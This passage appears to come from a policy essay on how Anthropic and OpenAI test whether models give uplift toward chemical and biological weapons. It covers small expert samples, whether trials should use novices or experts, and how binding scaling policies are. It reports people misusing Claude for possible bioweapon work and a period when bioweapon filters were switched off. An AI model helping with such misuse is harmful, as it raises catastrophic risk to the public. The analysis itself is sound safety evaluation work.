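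Ruling out the upper threshold is especially difficult because so few people are suitable to test. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts for its conclusion about novel weapons, and only three gave feedback on chemical ones. Even if nine experts had each made one independent attempt and all had failed, the true success rate could be as high as 28%.

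Anthropic had the same problem with its threshold for the automation of AI research, which doesn't involve operators. In February 2026, it said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared the research threshold met based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

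Acting on a forecast is even more cautious. OpenAI did something similar in biology in June 2025, when it prepared for a threshold it thought its next models would reach. This gives a company time to build safeguards before it needs them, but a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test.

### Whether to watch novices or experts

The argument for focusing on novices is that there are many of them. Righetti estimates that science and engineering graduates far outnumber people with doctorates in laboratory biology, so even a very low rate of malicious intent among the graduates could produce several attackers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had concentrated on non-experts after consulting biodefence specialists.

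The opposing argument is that a trial of novices will reveal the danger too late, because experts need the least help and so will be able to do something catastrophic with AI before novices can. The invented success curves in the previous section show how this could happen. Between the old and new models, the success rate rises from 0.2% to 5% for people with no skill (level 0) and from 60% to 86% for people at level 8. With 40 people per model, a trial at level 8 would produce on average about 24 successes with the old model and 34 with the new one, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. A trial of the same size at level 0 would produce about zero and two, which would be almost no evidence of a difference between the models.

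In this example, trials are most likely to detect an improvement when they test people of intermediate skill, who sometimes fail without the better model and often succeed with it. For known biological weapons, these might be science graduates with some laboratory experience. Among the most skilled people, at level 10, the success rate rises only from 88% to 95%, or from about 35 successes in 40 to 38, which a small trial could not distinguish from luck.

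A model with the knowledge of a good graduate student can teach a beginner a lot but has little to offer a leading virologist. According to WDBO, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that it had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 would help people who had basic training. Experts may therefore be the first able to carry out an attack with AI, even though AI greatly changes novices' abilities sooner.

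Which group matters more therefore depends on the weapon. Some experts could already make a known weapon, so a model mainly increases the number of other people who can. For a novel weapon, even a capable team may lack the necessary specialist, and a beginner with the same model would probably fail, so a trial of novices would reveal very little about that danger. This difference supports the two-level structure that both companies use, but most of the large trials so far have tested only the lower level.

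Righetti assumes that most of the people AI would newly enable are less likely than biologists to want an epidemic. If so, the argument from numbers is weaker, and a simple count of people would understate how much experts matter.

Recorded misuse seems to support monitoring experts as well as novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users Anthropic blocked in its biology cases were scientists. But filters designed to stop novices also make novices less likely to appear in such records.

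People who worry about novices can reply that trials underestimate determined amateurs. Brent and McKelvey describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a sufficiently motivated person can acquire practical skill without professional training, although making an explosive is a different task from growing a virus.

Choosing the wrong group to watch can also lead a company to the wrong safeguards, since filters that stop casual users may not stop a well-funded team. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, and that would make them unlikely to cause a catastrophe with a stolen model. It thinks this would probably require security at about level four on RAND's five-level scale. Under its own, more modest plan,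 Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses.

No company can run a large trial at every skill level for every model. A reasonable compromise would be to test every model on its own, run trials with people of intermediate skill when a model's scores rise sharply, and reserve the few available specialists for trials involving novel weapons. A null result among complete beginners should not count as evidence about either of the other groups.

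### How firmly the policies bind

A threshold matters only if the company does something when a model reaches it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

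Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard it recommends. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. Those promises apply to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, not to models that cross only the weapons thresholds.

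In his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that the earlier if-then rules were always less firm than they sounded.

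Safeguards can also be off when a policy requires them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The contractors were a much smaller group than the public, and the lapse doesn't show that any of them sought help with a weapon. But while the filters were off, the expertise floor for contractors was closer to the one evaluators measure without safeguards.

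Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, but according to GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic notes that laws such as SB 53 may define catastrophic risk with their own specific thresholds, which it addresses in separate compliance documents. Finding that a model is below one of the company's skill thresholds therefore doesn't determine what the law requires.
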